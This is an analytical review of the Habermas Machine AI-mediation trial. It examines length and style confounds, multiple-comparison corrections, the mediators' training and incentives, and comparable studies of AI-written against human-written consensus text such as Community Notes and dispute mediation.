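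A better solution is to change the lengths and ask people again. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to evaluate quality in fields such as law, faced the same difficulty. It notes that good legal writing may need length because it deals with edge cases and details. To separate length from quality, the study regenerated the weaker text in each pair to reverse which of the two was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 such pairs. The mediation trial could similarly limit the AI to drafts no longer than the human mediator's statement. The AI would then have to choose which points to leave out under the same limit.

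Such a limit would also address a possible side effect of selection. If length affected the rankings used to train the personalized reward model as it affected those in this trial, the model may have learned to predict higher rankings for longer statements. The simulated election would then tend to pick longer drafts from the sixteen. Tessler and colleagues do not report in the main text whether the winning drafts were longer than the losing ones.

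### What the third-party raters noticed

Participants rated how far they agreed with each statement and the quality of its argument. To learn how the two kinds of statement differed, Tessler and colleagues recruited 155 people outside the groups to score the statements on nine dimensions, with five raters per statement. These raters hadn't contributed opinions to the discussion, so they had less reason than group members to favor a statement that took their side. But they also couldn't say whether a member would feel represented by a statement.

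The raters found significant differences in four respects:

| Dimension | Coefficient for AI's statements (standard error) | P value | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | 0.449 (0.14) | 0.001 | 1.57 |
| Illogical | −0.26 (0.11) | 0.022 | 0.77 |
| Captures the majority's perspective | 0.225 (0.11) | 0.037 | 1.25 |
| Represents the writer's individual opinion | −0.226 (0.10) | 0.028 | 0.80 |

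A positive coefficient means the AI's statements scored higher, which is good for clarity and bad for illogicality. All four differences favour the AI. The odds ratios assume that the coefficients come from ordinal regression, the method the researchers describe for rating scales. If half of the human statements' ratings reach a given point on the scale, about 61% of the AI statements' ratings would reach it for clarity and informativeness, and about 56% for capturing the majority.

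The raters found no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority view, or were polarizing. The article gives a single coefficient for "clearer and more informative", which suggests that the raters answered one question about both. If so, the main text gives no results for two of the nine dimensions.

If there were no real differences and the nine tests were independent, the probability that at least one p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 37%. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.0056. Only the result for clarity and informativeness falls below this. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a more lenient method that Zilinskas and colleagues used for their French data, would also leave only that result significant, provided the two dimensions missing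 from the main text showed no difference.

Tessler and colleagues mention no correction for these tests in the main text. The P values they print are uncorrected, since they match the ordinary two-sided values for the z scores given with each result. For example, a z score of 2.28 has an uncorrected P value of about 0.022.

Outsiders probably did see some general difference in the AI's favour, and the other three results are part of the evidence for it. If the two kinds of statement didn't differ and the nine tests were independent, four or more of the tests would give p-values below 0.05 less than once in a thousand trials. The tests aren't independent, because a rater who likes a statement may mark it up on everything, so the true chance is higher. There is much weaker evidence that the AI's statements were better specifically at avoiding illogicality, capturing the majority's perspective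 or keeping the writer's opinion out.

The raters' scores for clarity and informativeness may partly reflect length. A text that is 20% longer has room for an extra sentence of information, and the researchers do not say in the main text that they controlled the scores for length.

### Claims that the statements were less biased

Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that participants rated the AI's statements as "more informative, clear, and unbiased". According to the summary printed with the article, external judges rated the statements higher for "quality, clarity, informativeness, and perceived fairness". The results in the main text support the claims about clarity and informativeness, but those ratings came from the 155 external judges, not the participants.

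There is less evidence for calling the AI's statements "unbiased". The closest finding is that raters thought they were less likely to represent the writer's individual opinion, which is one meaning of bias. But the difference was small and wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Human mediators have their own views on issues such as privatising the National Health Service, and some of these may have influenced what they wrote. It is less clear what raters would count as a language model's individual opinion, so they may have judged how personal the writing sounded.

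"Perceived fairness" is even harder to justify. Raters judged whether each statement was a fair summary of the opinions and whether it included the minority view, and the researchers found no significant difference between the AI's statements and the mediators' on either question. Unless one of the two dimensions missing from the main text supports the phrase, it must rest on the result about the writer's opinion, but a statement can sound impersonal and still leave people out. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of statement were equally fair.

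Members of the team later used better wording in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, where they write that raters "perceived" the AI's statements as "more impartial". This describes an impression, but it still leaves out how weak the evidence is.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's notice of the letter, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants' trust in the system may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and how the model was tuned. They call for research on how such perceptions affect the outcome. Their concern applies most directly to the project's other experiments, in which participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. In the human-mediator trial, beliefs about the author probably mattered less than the impression the text gave.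 An even, impersonal tone can make a statement seem neutral to a reader who knows nothing about its author.

### Polish and substance

Two statements can take the same position and still read very differently. Polish is the quality of the writing: its fluency, its structure and its tone. Substance is what the statement commits the group to and whose views it includes. Here is an invented statement with little polish:

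"Most of us don't want the age lowered but some do, and everyone says schools should teach more about politics so do that first."

A polished version might read:

"Most of us would keep the voting age at 18, though some would lower it. We all want schools to teach more about politics first."

Both versions report the same division of opinion and make the same proposal in about the same number of words. If a group preferred the polished version, it would be for the better wording, and its members would have learned nothing new about their common ground.

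The third-party ratings don't cleanly separate substance from polish. Capturing the majority's perspective, including the minority view and giving a fair summary are matters of substance, while avoiding illogicality is mostly a matter of coherence. The only result that survives a strict correction is for a rating that combines clarity, which is polish, with informativeness, which is closer to substance, so it can't show which of the two gave the AI its advantage. On the questions that were plainly about whose views a statement included, the outside raters saw either a small advantage for the AI or none.

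Polish probably helped, because training the writing model on statements with high quality ratings favored well-argued text, whatever position it took.

Evidence from other settings shows that style can affect people's choices about as much as would be needed to explain the preference in the trial. Of the features Zilinskas and colleagues measured, vocabulary variety and bold text had the most stable associations with winning. They measured vocabulary variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, and an advantage of one standard deviation went with 16.8% higher odds of winning. The same advantage in bold text went with 11.0% higher odds, but this association was much weaker in conversations of several turns, while the one for vocabulary variety hardly changed. Vocabulary variety is also more relevant to a short paragraph of political opinion, which has little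 to put in bold.

In their model, an answer one standard deviation higher in both length and vocabulary variety would have about 26% higher odds of winning, which means it would win about 56% of otherwise even contests. The match with the trial is a coincidence, because nobody has reported how the AI's vocabulary compared with the human mediators', and a standard deviation among chatbot answers may be very different from one among group statements. But two modest advantages in presentation can together produce a preference of this size.

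The French data also show how hard it is to separate such advantages afterwards. When Zilinskas and colleagues tested each type of formatting alone, headings were associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning and lists with 16.8%. When they tested all the types together, the figures fell to 9.1% and 6.6%, because answers with one kind of formatting tended to have the others. Group statements may present the same problem, since a writer who organises a paragraph well may also be better at noticing that a member's reason is missing. Part of the effect of representation would then be attributed to clarity.

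### Whether clarity is a confound

Clarity is a confound in testing whether an AI is better than a human mediator at finding a position that people can share. Both might identify the same compromise, and participants might prefer the AI's statement only because it is easier to read. A human mediator could easily remove that advantage by asking someone, or a language model, to edit the draft. If the AI helped only with editing, a group would have little reason to give it the whole task of mediation.

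For a practising mediator, however, wording is part of the work. People can't accept a proposal they don't understand, and they may reject one that seems to blame them even if they could live with its terms. Caucus mediation ends in a text, so a mediator who understands everyone's position but describes it badly hasn't finished the job. From this point of view, correcting for clarity would be odd because it would remove part of the skill being compared.

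The clarity's effect on the group matters more than its label. A clear statement can help members see exactly what they are accepting, which may lead some to decide against it, while a smooth but vague one can win broad approval by passing over the point in dispute. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, members of the team warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance. Third-party raters found the AI's statements more informative as well as clearer, which suggests that this did not happen in the trial's small groups. That is a reason to treat at least some of the clarity as good mediation.

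### Rewriting the human statements for style

Researchers could measure how much polish matters by editing the human mediators' statements without changing their substance. In a new trial, half of the groups, chosen at random, would compare the AI's statement with the human mediator's original. The other half would compare the AI's statement with an edited version of the human one. The editor would correct the grammar, reorder sentences and even out the tone, but would not add, drop or strengthen any claim, or change the length by more than a few words.

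If the AI won 56% of the comparisons with the mediators' original statements and about 50% of those with the edited versions, polish would explain its lead. If it won 56% of both, the lead would have to come from the substance or from something else the editing didn't change, such as the difference in length.

Keeping the substance fixed is difficult. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the same problem in tests for length bias, where researchers rewrite an answer to make it longer without adding information but may also change its fluency or style. Editing for style can likewise change what a statement claims. In the short example about the voting age, "everyone says schools should teach more" became "we all want schools to teach more", a slightly stronger commitment. A language model would be a risky editor, because it might turn a blunt claim into a compromise that the human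 mediator hadn't found. To catch such changes, people who don't know the purpose of the trial could list the claims in each version, and the researchers could discard any edit that altered the list.

Readers can judge content and style separately when asked. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators chose which of two texts better answered a request and, separately, which better matched a given author's style. They agreed strongly about content (0.779 on the researchers' measure) and somewhat less about style, where preferences varied more from person to person. One editor's idea of good style may therefore not suit every group, so a trial would do better to use several editors.

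An editor could also do the reverse and rewrite the AI's statements in the rougher style of an ordinary participant, without changing their claims. If the AI's advantage came from finding better common ground, participants should still prefer its statements to the human mediators' originals.

Such a trial would have to be large. If every ranking were independent, researchers would need about 1,080 rankings in each half to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 56% preference from a 50% one. If polish explained only half of the lead, they would need about 4,300 in each half to distinguish 56% from 53%. The original trial produced at most about 1,450 rankings in all, and both requirements would be higher because rankings are clustered within groups.

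## The human mediators' training, time and pay

The human mediators were ordinary participants drawn at random from the groups. Tessler and colleagues write that the mediators were "trained to write effective group statements", but later call them "incentivized but nonprofessional". The project's online explainer calls them untrained.

These descriptions are compatible if they refer to different things. The researchers taught the mediators this particular task but did not choose them for mediation experience, though a few may have had some. The main text does not describe the training, and refers readers to the supplementary materials for the full instructions and a longer discussion. The training was probably brief, because the mediators were crowdworkers taking part in a four-round session. Introductory courses for professional mediators commonly last about 40 hours, much of it spent on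 role play with feedback.

It is therefore wrong to say the mediators were "untrained" in the trial, though the word fairly describes their background. Calling them "trained" is accurate but easy to misread, since a trained mediator usually means someone who has taken a course like that.

### Picking a mediator at random

Because the 75 mediators in the trial were randomly assigned to the role, they represent the participants in general. Volunteers might have been unusually confident or fond of writing, and it would be hard to say whom they represented.

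But a real group would usually ask someone who writes well to draft its statement, rather than choose a member at random. Because the AI's lead was small, that could change the result. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration of selection, a 56% preference means that readers like the average AI statement about 0.21 standard deviations more than the average human one. Suppose also that differences between writers account for 10% of the variation in how much readers like human statements, and that the rest comes from the topic, the reader and luck.

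On those assumptions, statements by the best of six writers would average 0.40 standard deviations above the human mean, and the AI's share would fall to about 45%. But a group can't measure writing ability perfectly. If its judgement had a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, the gain would be 0.20 standard deviations, and the AI and the chosen writer would be about even. The 10% figure is invented, but it isn't large.

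Tessler and colleagues do not report in the main text how many rounds each mediator won, but their published data might show how much the mediators really differed. Each wrote only four statements, so luck alone would make some look gifted. If every mediator had a 40% chance of winning each round, about 13 of the 75 would win at least three rounds and about 10 would win none. Many more mediators at both extremes would suggest that some were much better than others, or that some groups were much easier to please.

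### A few minutes and no questions

In each round, the human mediator had to combine as many as five short opinions into one statement. Most opinions contained a position and a reason for it. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, five opinions of average length take about a minute and a half to read. The mediator then had to work out what the members could agree on and express it in about 105 words.

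Tessler and colleagues say that the human mediators needed several minutes to write a group statement, while the system needed seconds. They do not say in the main text how long the mediators were allowed, or whether most of them used all of that time. This matters for the comparison because a mediator who had ten minutes and chose to stop after four was not limited by time in the way that one who ran out halfway through a second draft was.

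The mediators could not ask members what their opinions meant or show anyone a draft. For example, a member of the group discussing the voting age might write that "sixteen-year-olds aren't ready". This could mean that sixteen-year-olds know too little about politics, or that other people influence them too easily. Better civic education would address the first worry but might not address the second. The mediator had to guess which worry the member meant, though one question would have been enough to find out.

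The Habermas Machine could not ask members to clarify their opinions either, but this restriction probably put the human mediators at a greater disadvantage. The researchers had built and trained the system specifically to turn typed opinions into a statement, whereas people are used to asking when something is unclear. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests that a future system could ask a member for more information when its reward model's prediction of that member's preferences is uncertain. If such a system were compared with human mediators, they should be able to ask questions too.

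The main text is also unclear about whether the mediators wrote down their own opinions on each question before drafting the group's. If they did, arguing for one side may have made it harder to write for both, which might help explain why the outside raters saw slightly more of the writer's own opinion in the human statements. Even if they didn't, British policy affected them personally, whereas a professional mediator normally has no stake in the dispute.

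### What the bonus could buy

Tessler and colleagues promised the mediators a "generous financial bonus" each time their statement was the group's most preferred, up to a total of roughly 50% of base pay. If this was split evenly over the four rounds, each win was worth about 12.5% of base pay, and a mediator who won 40% of rounds would expect about 20% extra. The main text does not specify how the bonus was split or what happened in a tie, which could occur if a group member was missing.

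The bonus could reach half the base pay, but the reward for a little extra care in any one round was small. Suppose that rereading the opinions raises a mediator's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. The expected gain is a tenth of the round's 12.5% bonus, or 1.25% of base pay. If the base pay covered an hour's work, that is 45 seconds' pay. But the mediators had to stay for the whole session anyway, so extra care required little except concentration. People also like to win, and the mediators knew from the bonus what counted as winning.

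The bonus could probably make mediators try harder. They might, for example, read the fifth opinion as closely as the first, or check a draft before submitting it. It would be harder for a bonus to improve their skill in a single session. Finding words that two people who disagree will both accept takes practice, and practice helps most when the writer learns how earlier attempts went. Even if the mediators heard the result of every round, which is not stated in the main text, they would have had only three results to learn from before writing their last statement.

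The bonus makes it less likely that the human statements lost because the mediators were careless, but it is only weak evidence that the mediators knew how to do the job well.

### Writing for three members out of five

The payment rule may also have encouraged mediators to write for a majority instead of the whole group. In a full group of five choosing between two statements, the "most preferred" one is presumably the one that at least three members rank first. If so, mediators earned as much for a 3–2 win as for a unanimous one. A mediator who could see that three members were on one side might earn more by writing for them and ignoring the other two.

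The table compares three invented statements for a group split three to two, on the assumption that each member chooses independently between the human mediator's statement and the AI's.

| Human mediator's statement | Chance that each of the three prefers it | Chance that each of the two prefers it | Average share of rankings | Chance of winning the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for all five | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
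| Written for the three, and they like it | 80% | 5% | 50% | 55% |
| Written for the three, but they like it less | 70% | 5% | 44% | 39% |

In the second row, the mediator wins the bonus more often than with the inclusive statement, although the average share of rankings is the same. If the other two members never preferred the statement, its average share of rankings would fall to 48%, but the mediator would still win the bonus 51% of the time. A mediator could therefore earn slightly more with a slightly lower share of rankings, the measure used for the 56% figure.

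The third row shows why this is risky. A mediator who has given up on two members needs the support of all the other three, and usually loses the round if one of them doesn't give it. An inclusive statement can still win the round without the support of two members.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that the mediators often took this gamble. The outside raters found no significant difference between the human and AI statements in whether they included the minority view. A mediator with a few minutes to write may never have thought about the payment rule in this way. The AI system was also pulled towards the majority, because its simulated election chose drafts by majority preference. Still, the researchers could have avoided the problem by paying mediators 2.5% of base pay for each member who preferred their statement. The maximum bonus would have been the same, and mediators would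 have been paid for the result that the trial reported.

### What professional mediators do

Professional caucus mediation is mostly conversation. The mediator meets privately with each party and asks what they want, why they want it and what they are afraid of losing. Parties with incompatible demands may have compatible reasons for them. The mediator then suggests possible terms, learns which ones each party could accept, and changes the proposal before anyone has to accept or reject it in front of the others.

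Drafting is part of mediation. At Camp David in September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter and his team mediated between the leaders of Egypt and Israel, who spent most of the talks apart. The Americans took a single text back and forth between the two sides and revised it more than twenty times over thirteen days. The human mediators in the trial also wrote a text for people who did not meet, but they wrote it only once and received no criticism of it.

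Facilitators, who run group discussions, do a related job. In *Opening the black box*, a published conversation about facilitation, one speaker rejects the idea of "machine-like facilitators" who only enforce the rules and make sure everybody has a chance to speak. The speaker sees the work as relational, compares it to care work, and thinks neglect of this side of the job leads some people to want AI facilitators. The speaker also thinks professional and lay facilitators can learn from each other.

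Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships. At a talk by two of the researchers, reported in the GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an audience member asked whether the system helps people reach agreement through argument or only refines the common ground they already have. Tessler replied that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and suggested hybrid models that would keep important parts of ordinary discussion.

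Even in the full procedure, participants work in private, so they never defend a view to one another. In *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025), Palomo Hernández objects that the procedure takes people's preferences as given, when deliberation should also let them consider what their preferences ought to be. A mediator in conversation can help with that by asking a party to reconsider a demand. The human mediators in the trial could only work with the opinions they received.

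Palomo Hernández also argues that the system's design leaves no room for a discussion to end without agreement. This is overstated, because a group statement can record members' disagreements. But a professional mediator who finds no basis for a settlement can say so and stop, or come back another day, whereas in the trial both the human mediator and the AI had to produce a statement in every round.

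### Whether professionals would have written better statements

There are good reasons to expect professional mediators to do better than the trial's mediators. Professionals have practice in describing a dispute in terms that neither side finds insulting, and in keeping their own views out of it. They may also be better at seeing which part of an opinion is essential to its author and which part the author would give up. They wouldn't need to be much better to match the AI. On the same assumptions as before, it would be enough to raise readers' liking by 0.21 standard deviations.

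However, a professional mediator given the same task would be unable to use most of their usual methods, since they would have only five typed paragraphs and could not hear tone of voice or ask follow-up questions. Professional training also doesn't teach people to predict how UK crowdworkers will rank two paragraphs about the voting age. The training might even be a handicap, because the rankings measured agreement. A careful mediator might accurately write that the group remains divided on the main question and lose to a statement that took an easy-to-agree-with position on a side issue.

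The strongest human competitors in this task may be people who draft committee reports or joint statements. They have more practice than mediators at writing for a group, which is the part of a mediator's job that the trial tested. Testing both experienced drafters and professional mediators, and letting some of the mediators talk to the group, would help to separate writing skill from skill in dealing with people.

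Human mediators would not necessarily win easily if conversation were allowed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues on Stanford's online platform for deliberative polling, where participants discuss an issue in small groups. Participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators on several questions, such as whether they had considered opposing arguments. Managing a discussion is only part of a mediator's work, but software can apparently do that part to participants' satisfaction.

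Professional mediators would probably have narrowed the gap with the AI in the trial, and might well have closed it, because the gap was small and the human mediators were beginners. A large win for professionals seems less likely while the task consists only of reading and writing. If they have a bigger advantage, it should appear in results that the trial wasn't designed to detect. A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the researchers did not measure how participants' attitudes towards each other changed, so a mediator who increased respect between opponents but wrote a slightly clumsier statement would have lost.

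How much that matters depends on what the group needs. The team notes in its essay that conflict resolution may put trust and empathy first, while deliberation in business or politics may aim mainly at an agreed text. A good drafter is useful to a school board that wants a paragraph for its minutes, but even an excellent paragraph may not do much for neighbours who have stopped speaking to each other.

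### The human baseline each claim needs

Claims about the Habermas Machine and human mediators range from modest to very ambitious, and each requires a comparison with a different kind of mediator.

| Claim | Human baseline needed | Did the trial test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups prefer the system's statements to those of a typical member | A participant chosen at random, with brief training | Yes |
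| A group should use the system instead of asking one of its members to draft | The member whom the group would choose | Only partly |
| The system can replace a facilitator's written summary | A trained facilitator with the same opinions to read | No |
| AI mediates better than professionals do | A professional with time, conversation and feedback on drafts | No |

For the last claim, the AI should also have its full procedure, including the critique phase. Otherwise the comparison would unfairly favour the human, as the trial may have unfairly favoured the AI.

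Tessler and colleagues say the result shows that the system's task is "nontrivial and indeed challenging for humans". It does show that beginners with a few minutes don't usually beat a system trained for the task, but not whether professional mediators would find the task hard. The researchers put "superhuman" in quotation marks and say the system is promising mainly because it could save time, treat members fairly and scale to larger groups. That emphasis is sensible, since a claim of superhuman mediation would need the baseline in the last row of the table.

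The claim about time is the easiest to defend with the mediators the study used, because a professional would also need minutes to read and write while the rest of the group waited. That delay is a drawback in a one-hour online session, but it would hardly matter in a citizens' assembly that meets over several weekends, where an organiser would gladly wait an hour for a better statement.

For large groups, the system should be compared with a team of human facilitators rather than a single amateur, with the cost of each included. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says that it would be impossible for a human to aggregate twenty, one hundred or one thousand opinions. For twenty, this is surely wrong, because twenty opinions of the trial's average length come to 1,300 words, which a person can read in under six minutes. A hundred would take about half an hour. A thousand would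 take four and a half hours to read once and would be much harder to remember, but an organiser with a thousand participants would normally hire a team. The essay proposes dividing such a group into a hundred tables of ten and combining their statements in stages, which people could also do with a facilitator at each table.

The essay also suggests that a human facilitator could use the system to write first drafts and then edit them before the group sees them. To test that, researchers would need to have the same facilitators work with the tool in some groups and without it in others. This comparison may be the most useful one for people who already run deliberations, because they would learn whether the tool improves their own work.

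## Other comparisons of AI-written and human-written text

The human-mediator trial compared one AI system with 75 human writers on one kind of task. If other AI systems also beat other writers at similar tasks, the 56% preference for the AI's statements is less likely to be due to those particular 75 people. The margins in such tests vary widely, perhaps largely because of differences in what the human writers were trying to do.

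### Replications and reanalyses

As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the human-mediator trial with new groups and new human mediators to see whether the AI's share would again be near 56%. There also seems to be no published reanalysis of the original comparison, although *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that the project's data are on GitHub.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) reanalysed another part of the data in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* to find out whether ambiguous statements attract wider support because each reader can interpret them differently. They measure ambiguity by asking a varied set of raters how a statement applies to concrete cases. For example, a statement that young people should "have more of a voice" might or might not permit votes at 16 in local elections, while a statement that the voting age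 should stay at 18 in all elections clearly prohibits them.

Each rater says whether the statement permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The researchers combine the two answers into a score of 1 (permits), 0 (prohibits) or one half (the rater can't say). If x is the average score across raters, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x). Disagreement is 0 when the raters are unanimous, 1 when they split evenly, and 0.36 when they split nine to one. The statement's ambiguity is its average disagreement over all the cases.

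Dong and colleagues applied this to the Habermas Machine's statements on eight topics, with about 70 statements for each. Language models wrote the cases and served as the raters. In groups that had started with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal, fewer members strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more were neutral or agreed slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed.

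Among the AI's own statements, the vaguer ones got weaker support and did not win over opponents, which counts against the idea that the AI won approval by being vague. But the analysis left out the human mediators' statements, so it can't show whether the AI's were more or less vague than theirs. It also did not account for length. The measure of vagueness is unproven for group statements. In the researchers' one test of it against real people, on 20 policies about speech at US universities, the simulated raters' ordering of the policies had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human raters'.

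### The predecessor against members' own opinions

Two years before the *Science* article, Bakker and colleagues compared statements from the Habermas Machine's predecessor with statements from the same underlying language model without the special training, given only instructions or a few examples. Participants preferred the predecessor's statements in more than 70% of these comparisons.

The second comparison was with opinions written by participants rather than by mediators. Each member of a four-person group wrote an opinion, and the system wrote three statements based on all four. Each member then rated how much they agreed with the three statements and with the other members' three opinions, which were shown anonymously. The researchers compared the ratings in two ways.

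| Comparison for each member | AI ahead, familiar topics | AI ahead, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the statements against average rating of the opinions | 78% | 76% |
| Favourite statement against favourite opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

The comparison in the first row is biased towards the AI because it uses average ratings. In a divided group, each member will reject some of the others' opinions, which lowers the opinions' average, while all three AI statements are meant to be acceptable to the whole group. For example, if a member rates the other three members' opinions 7, 4 and 1 on the seven-point scale and each AI statement 5, the AI has the higher average, 5 to 4, even though the member's favourite text is another person's opinion.

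Comparing favourites removes that problem but leaves a larger one. As Bakker and colleagues acknowledge, participants did not write their opinions with consensus in mind. They were stating their own views. A text designed to win agreement could be expected to do better, so its lead of 65% to 35% is arguably less impressive than the later 56% against people who were also trying to win agreement. Readers could probably also tell the two kinds of text apart. In one printed example, the AI's statement begins "We believe", while one of the opinions begins "I think" and another simply "Yes".

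Another experiment in the same work gives more evidence about why people liked the AI's statements. The researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the system without telling the group. The members whose opinions were missing agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same.

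If members had approved of the statements only because they were well written, leaving out a member's opinion should not have affected that member's approval. So at least some of the approval depended on what members had said, which is good evidence that the predecessor did more than write well. But a human mediator's statement would presumably also suit the people whose opinions the mediator had read, so the experiment can't show whether the AI was better than a person at taking opinions into account.

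### Consensus notes on social media

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. Like a group statement, a note has to appeal to people with different views, because it appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In 2024, 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed a note had none with enough support to appear.

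*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that combines several users' notes into one. It works much like the Habermas Machine. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, drafts 100 versions from the existing notes, and a second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a jury of randomly chosen raters would rate each one. In a test on older posts, the simulated jury picked people's highest-rated note 70% of the time, compared with about 36% for guessing.

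The researchers recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare the AI's notes with human ones. For each of 12 posts, participants saw the AI's note and the best existing human note, in random order and without being told which was which. They chose the AI's note 75.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 71% to 79%). Even when they had rated both notes "helpful", they chose the AI's 68.9% of the time.

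This lead is much bigger than the Habermas Machine's, but the conditions favoured the AI. The researchers left out every post on which a human note had already won enough support, which removed the best human notes from the comparison. They also kept a post only if their own model had scored the AI's note above the human one. Both choices make sense for a tool meant to help where human notes have failed, but they make the result a poor guide to how the AI would do against human notes in general.

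The AI could also draw on several human notes, each written by one person. All notes had the same limit of 280 characters, not counting links. This controlled length more strictly than the mediation trial did, but the AI's notes could still be longer within the limit. In the researchers' example, about a promise by President Biden to cancel medical debt, the AI's note combines points from separate human notes and is longer than any of them.

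The study included a follow-up in which 20 people compared the selected AI note with a randomly chosen draft from the same system, a version of the test that the mediation trial lacked. They preferred the selected note 61.5% of the time. Selection improved the result even when both drew on the same human notes, with people preferring the selected note 59.1% of the time.

The two results give a rough estimate of how often an unselected draft would have beaten the human notes. In log-odds, the AI's lead over the human notes is 1.11 and the advantage from selection is 0.47. If preferences add up as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the remaining 0.64 corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. Selection would then account for roughly two-fifths of the lead, and the drafts themselves for the rest. The estimate combines different people and different sets of posts, so it shouldn't be relied on heavily.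 But it suggests that the AI's drafts can beat human text without selection when the human text is one person's note and the AI has several such notes to work from.

X has since allowed AI systems to submit their own notes, and the results on the real platform are more mixed. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test, 18.02% of human notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 13.07% of notes by the researchers' AI writer. But raters marked down fewer of the AI's notes as unhelpful (1.12% against 4.13%), and the average scores were similar. The comparison is also unfair to the AI in one respect, because its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, and the platform's scoring penalises notes with few ratings.

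The same AI writer had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. This is compatible with the first result, because that result counts notes and this one counts people. Suppose nine people write one note each and all fail, while a tenth writes eleven notes and four succeed. Then 20% of the human notes succeed, yet an AI with a 13% success rate does better than nine of the ten writers. The real pattern is less extreme, since the AI also did better than 78.4% of the people who had written at least 30 notes. Apparently a minority of skilled writers are better than the AI and write a large share of the successful notes.

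The mediation trial leaves the same possibility open because it picked its human mediators at random. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites early evidence that AI writers "outperform the average human notewriter", which is a fair description as long as the comparison is limited to the average.

Much of the value of AI writers on X may come from notes that people wouldn't have written. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of helpful notes shown, and most of their helpful notes were on posts for which no human had proposed a note. This is a good reason to use AI writers, but it doesn't show which text people would prefer if they had both.

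### Mediators in a consumer dispute

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test involving actual conflict. It used recorded arguments between pairs of people playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer believes he ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and received a generic one, while the seller denies ever describing it as a Bryant jersey. Each has posted a bad review of the other.

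The human mediators were novices from an online recruitment platform. They read a recorded argument message by message, decided whether and when to step in, and wrote what they would say. GPT-4 did the same. The researchers then took 20 arguments in which both had stepped in and asked 106 other people, who did not know which intervention was whose, to pick the more effective one. Seventy-one (67%) chose the AI's and 35 chose the human's.

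If the 106 choices were independent, the uncertainty range would be about 58% to 76%. The true range is probably wider because all the choices concerned the same 20 pairs of interventions. The researchers report no control for length. They paid the novices a bonus for stepping in when an argument was heading for deadlock and staying out when it wasn't, but not for the wording of their messages. In the Habermas Machine trial, the mediators' bonus depended directly on whether the group preferred their text.

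The judges were bystanders, and no buyer or seller received the AI's message. An angry buyer might have ignored an intervention that sounded sensible to a bystander. In a second study, Hale and colleagues put novice human mediators into 98 live arguments. The pairs reached a settlement 81% of the time when the mediator stepped in and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference small enough to be chance. Mediators may well have stepped into the harder arguments, which would hide some of their benefit. Still, novices may be a weak baseline, because if their help makes little difference, an AI can beat them without helping much.

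The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a later model, when it would have stepped into each live argument. Arguments ended in deadlock 11% of the time when the human mediator's timing was relatively close to the model's, and 29% of the time when it wasn't. In an easy argument, the human and the model might both stay quiet, which counts as close agreement, and the pair would probably settle anyway. The difference therefore doesn't show that following the AI's advice would prevent deadlock. The same pattern appeared when the researchers looked only at mediators who had stepped in and compared their reasons with the model's, which easy arguments don't explain as readily. Hale and colleagues say a definitive verdict requires a study in which an AI mediates between two live disputants.

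The table sets the paired comparisons side by side.

| Study | What the human text was | Did readers know the author? | Length | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | A statement for the group, with a bonus if the group preferred it | Probably not | AI's about 20% longer; endorsement result held with length controlled | 56% |
| Bakker and colleagues | Another member's own opinion | No names, but easy to guess | No control reported | 65% (favourites) |
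| Hale and colleagues | A novice's message to two disputants, with a bonus for timing | No | No control reported | 67% |
| De and colleagues | The best note so far on a post where no note had succeeded | No | Same 280-character limit | 75% |

AI-written text did better than human-written text in all four studies, so the AI's lead in the mediation trial probably did not depend on the particular people who served as mediators. But the lead was smallest in the one study where the human writers had the same task as the AI and were rewarded for doing it well. The studies also used different models, tasks and readers, so weaker human baselines may not fully explain the larger leads. Four studies are too few to separate these causes, and they are not fully independent, since Michiel Bakker co-authored three of them.

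### Persuading a reader and speaking for a group

Researchers have also compared AI with human experts at political persuasion. Experts are a more demanding baseline than novices or crowdworkers, but an AI's success at persuasion is not necessarily evidence about how well it mediates.

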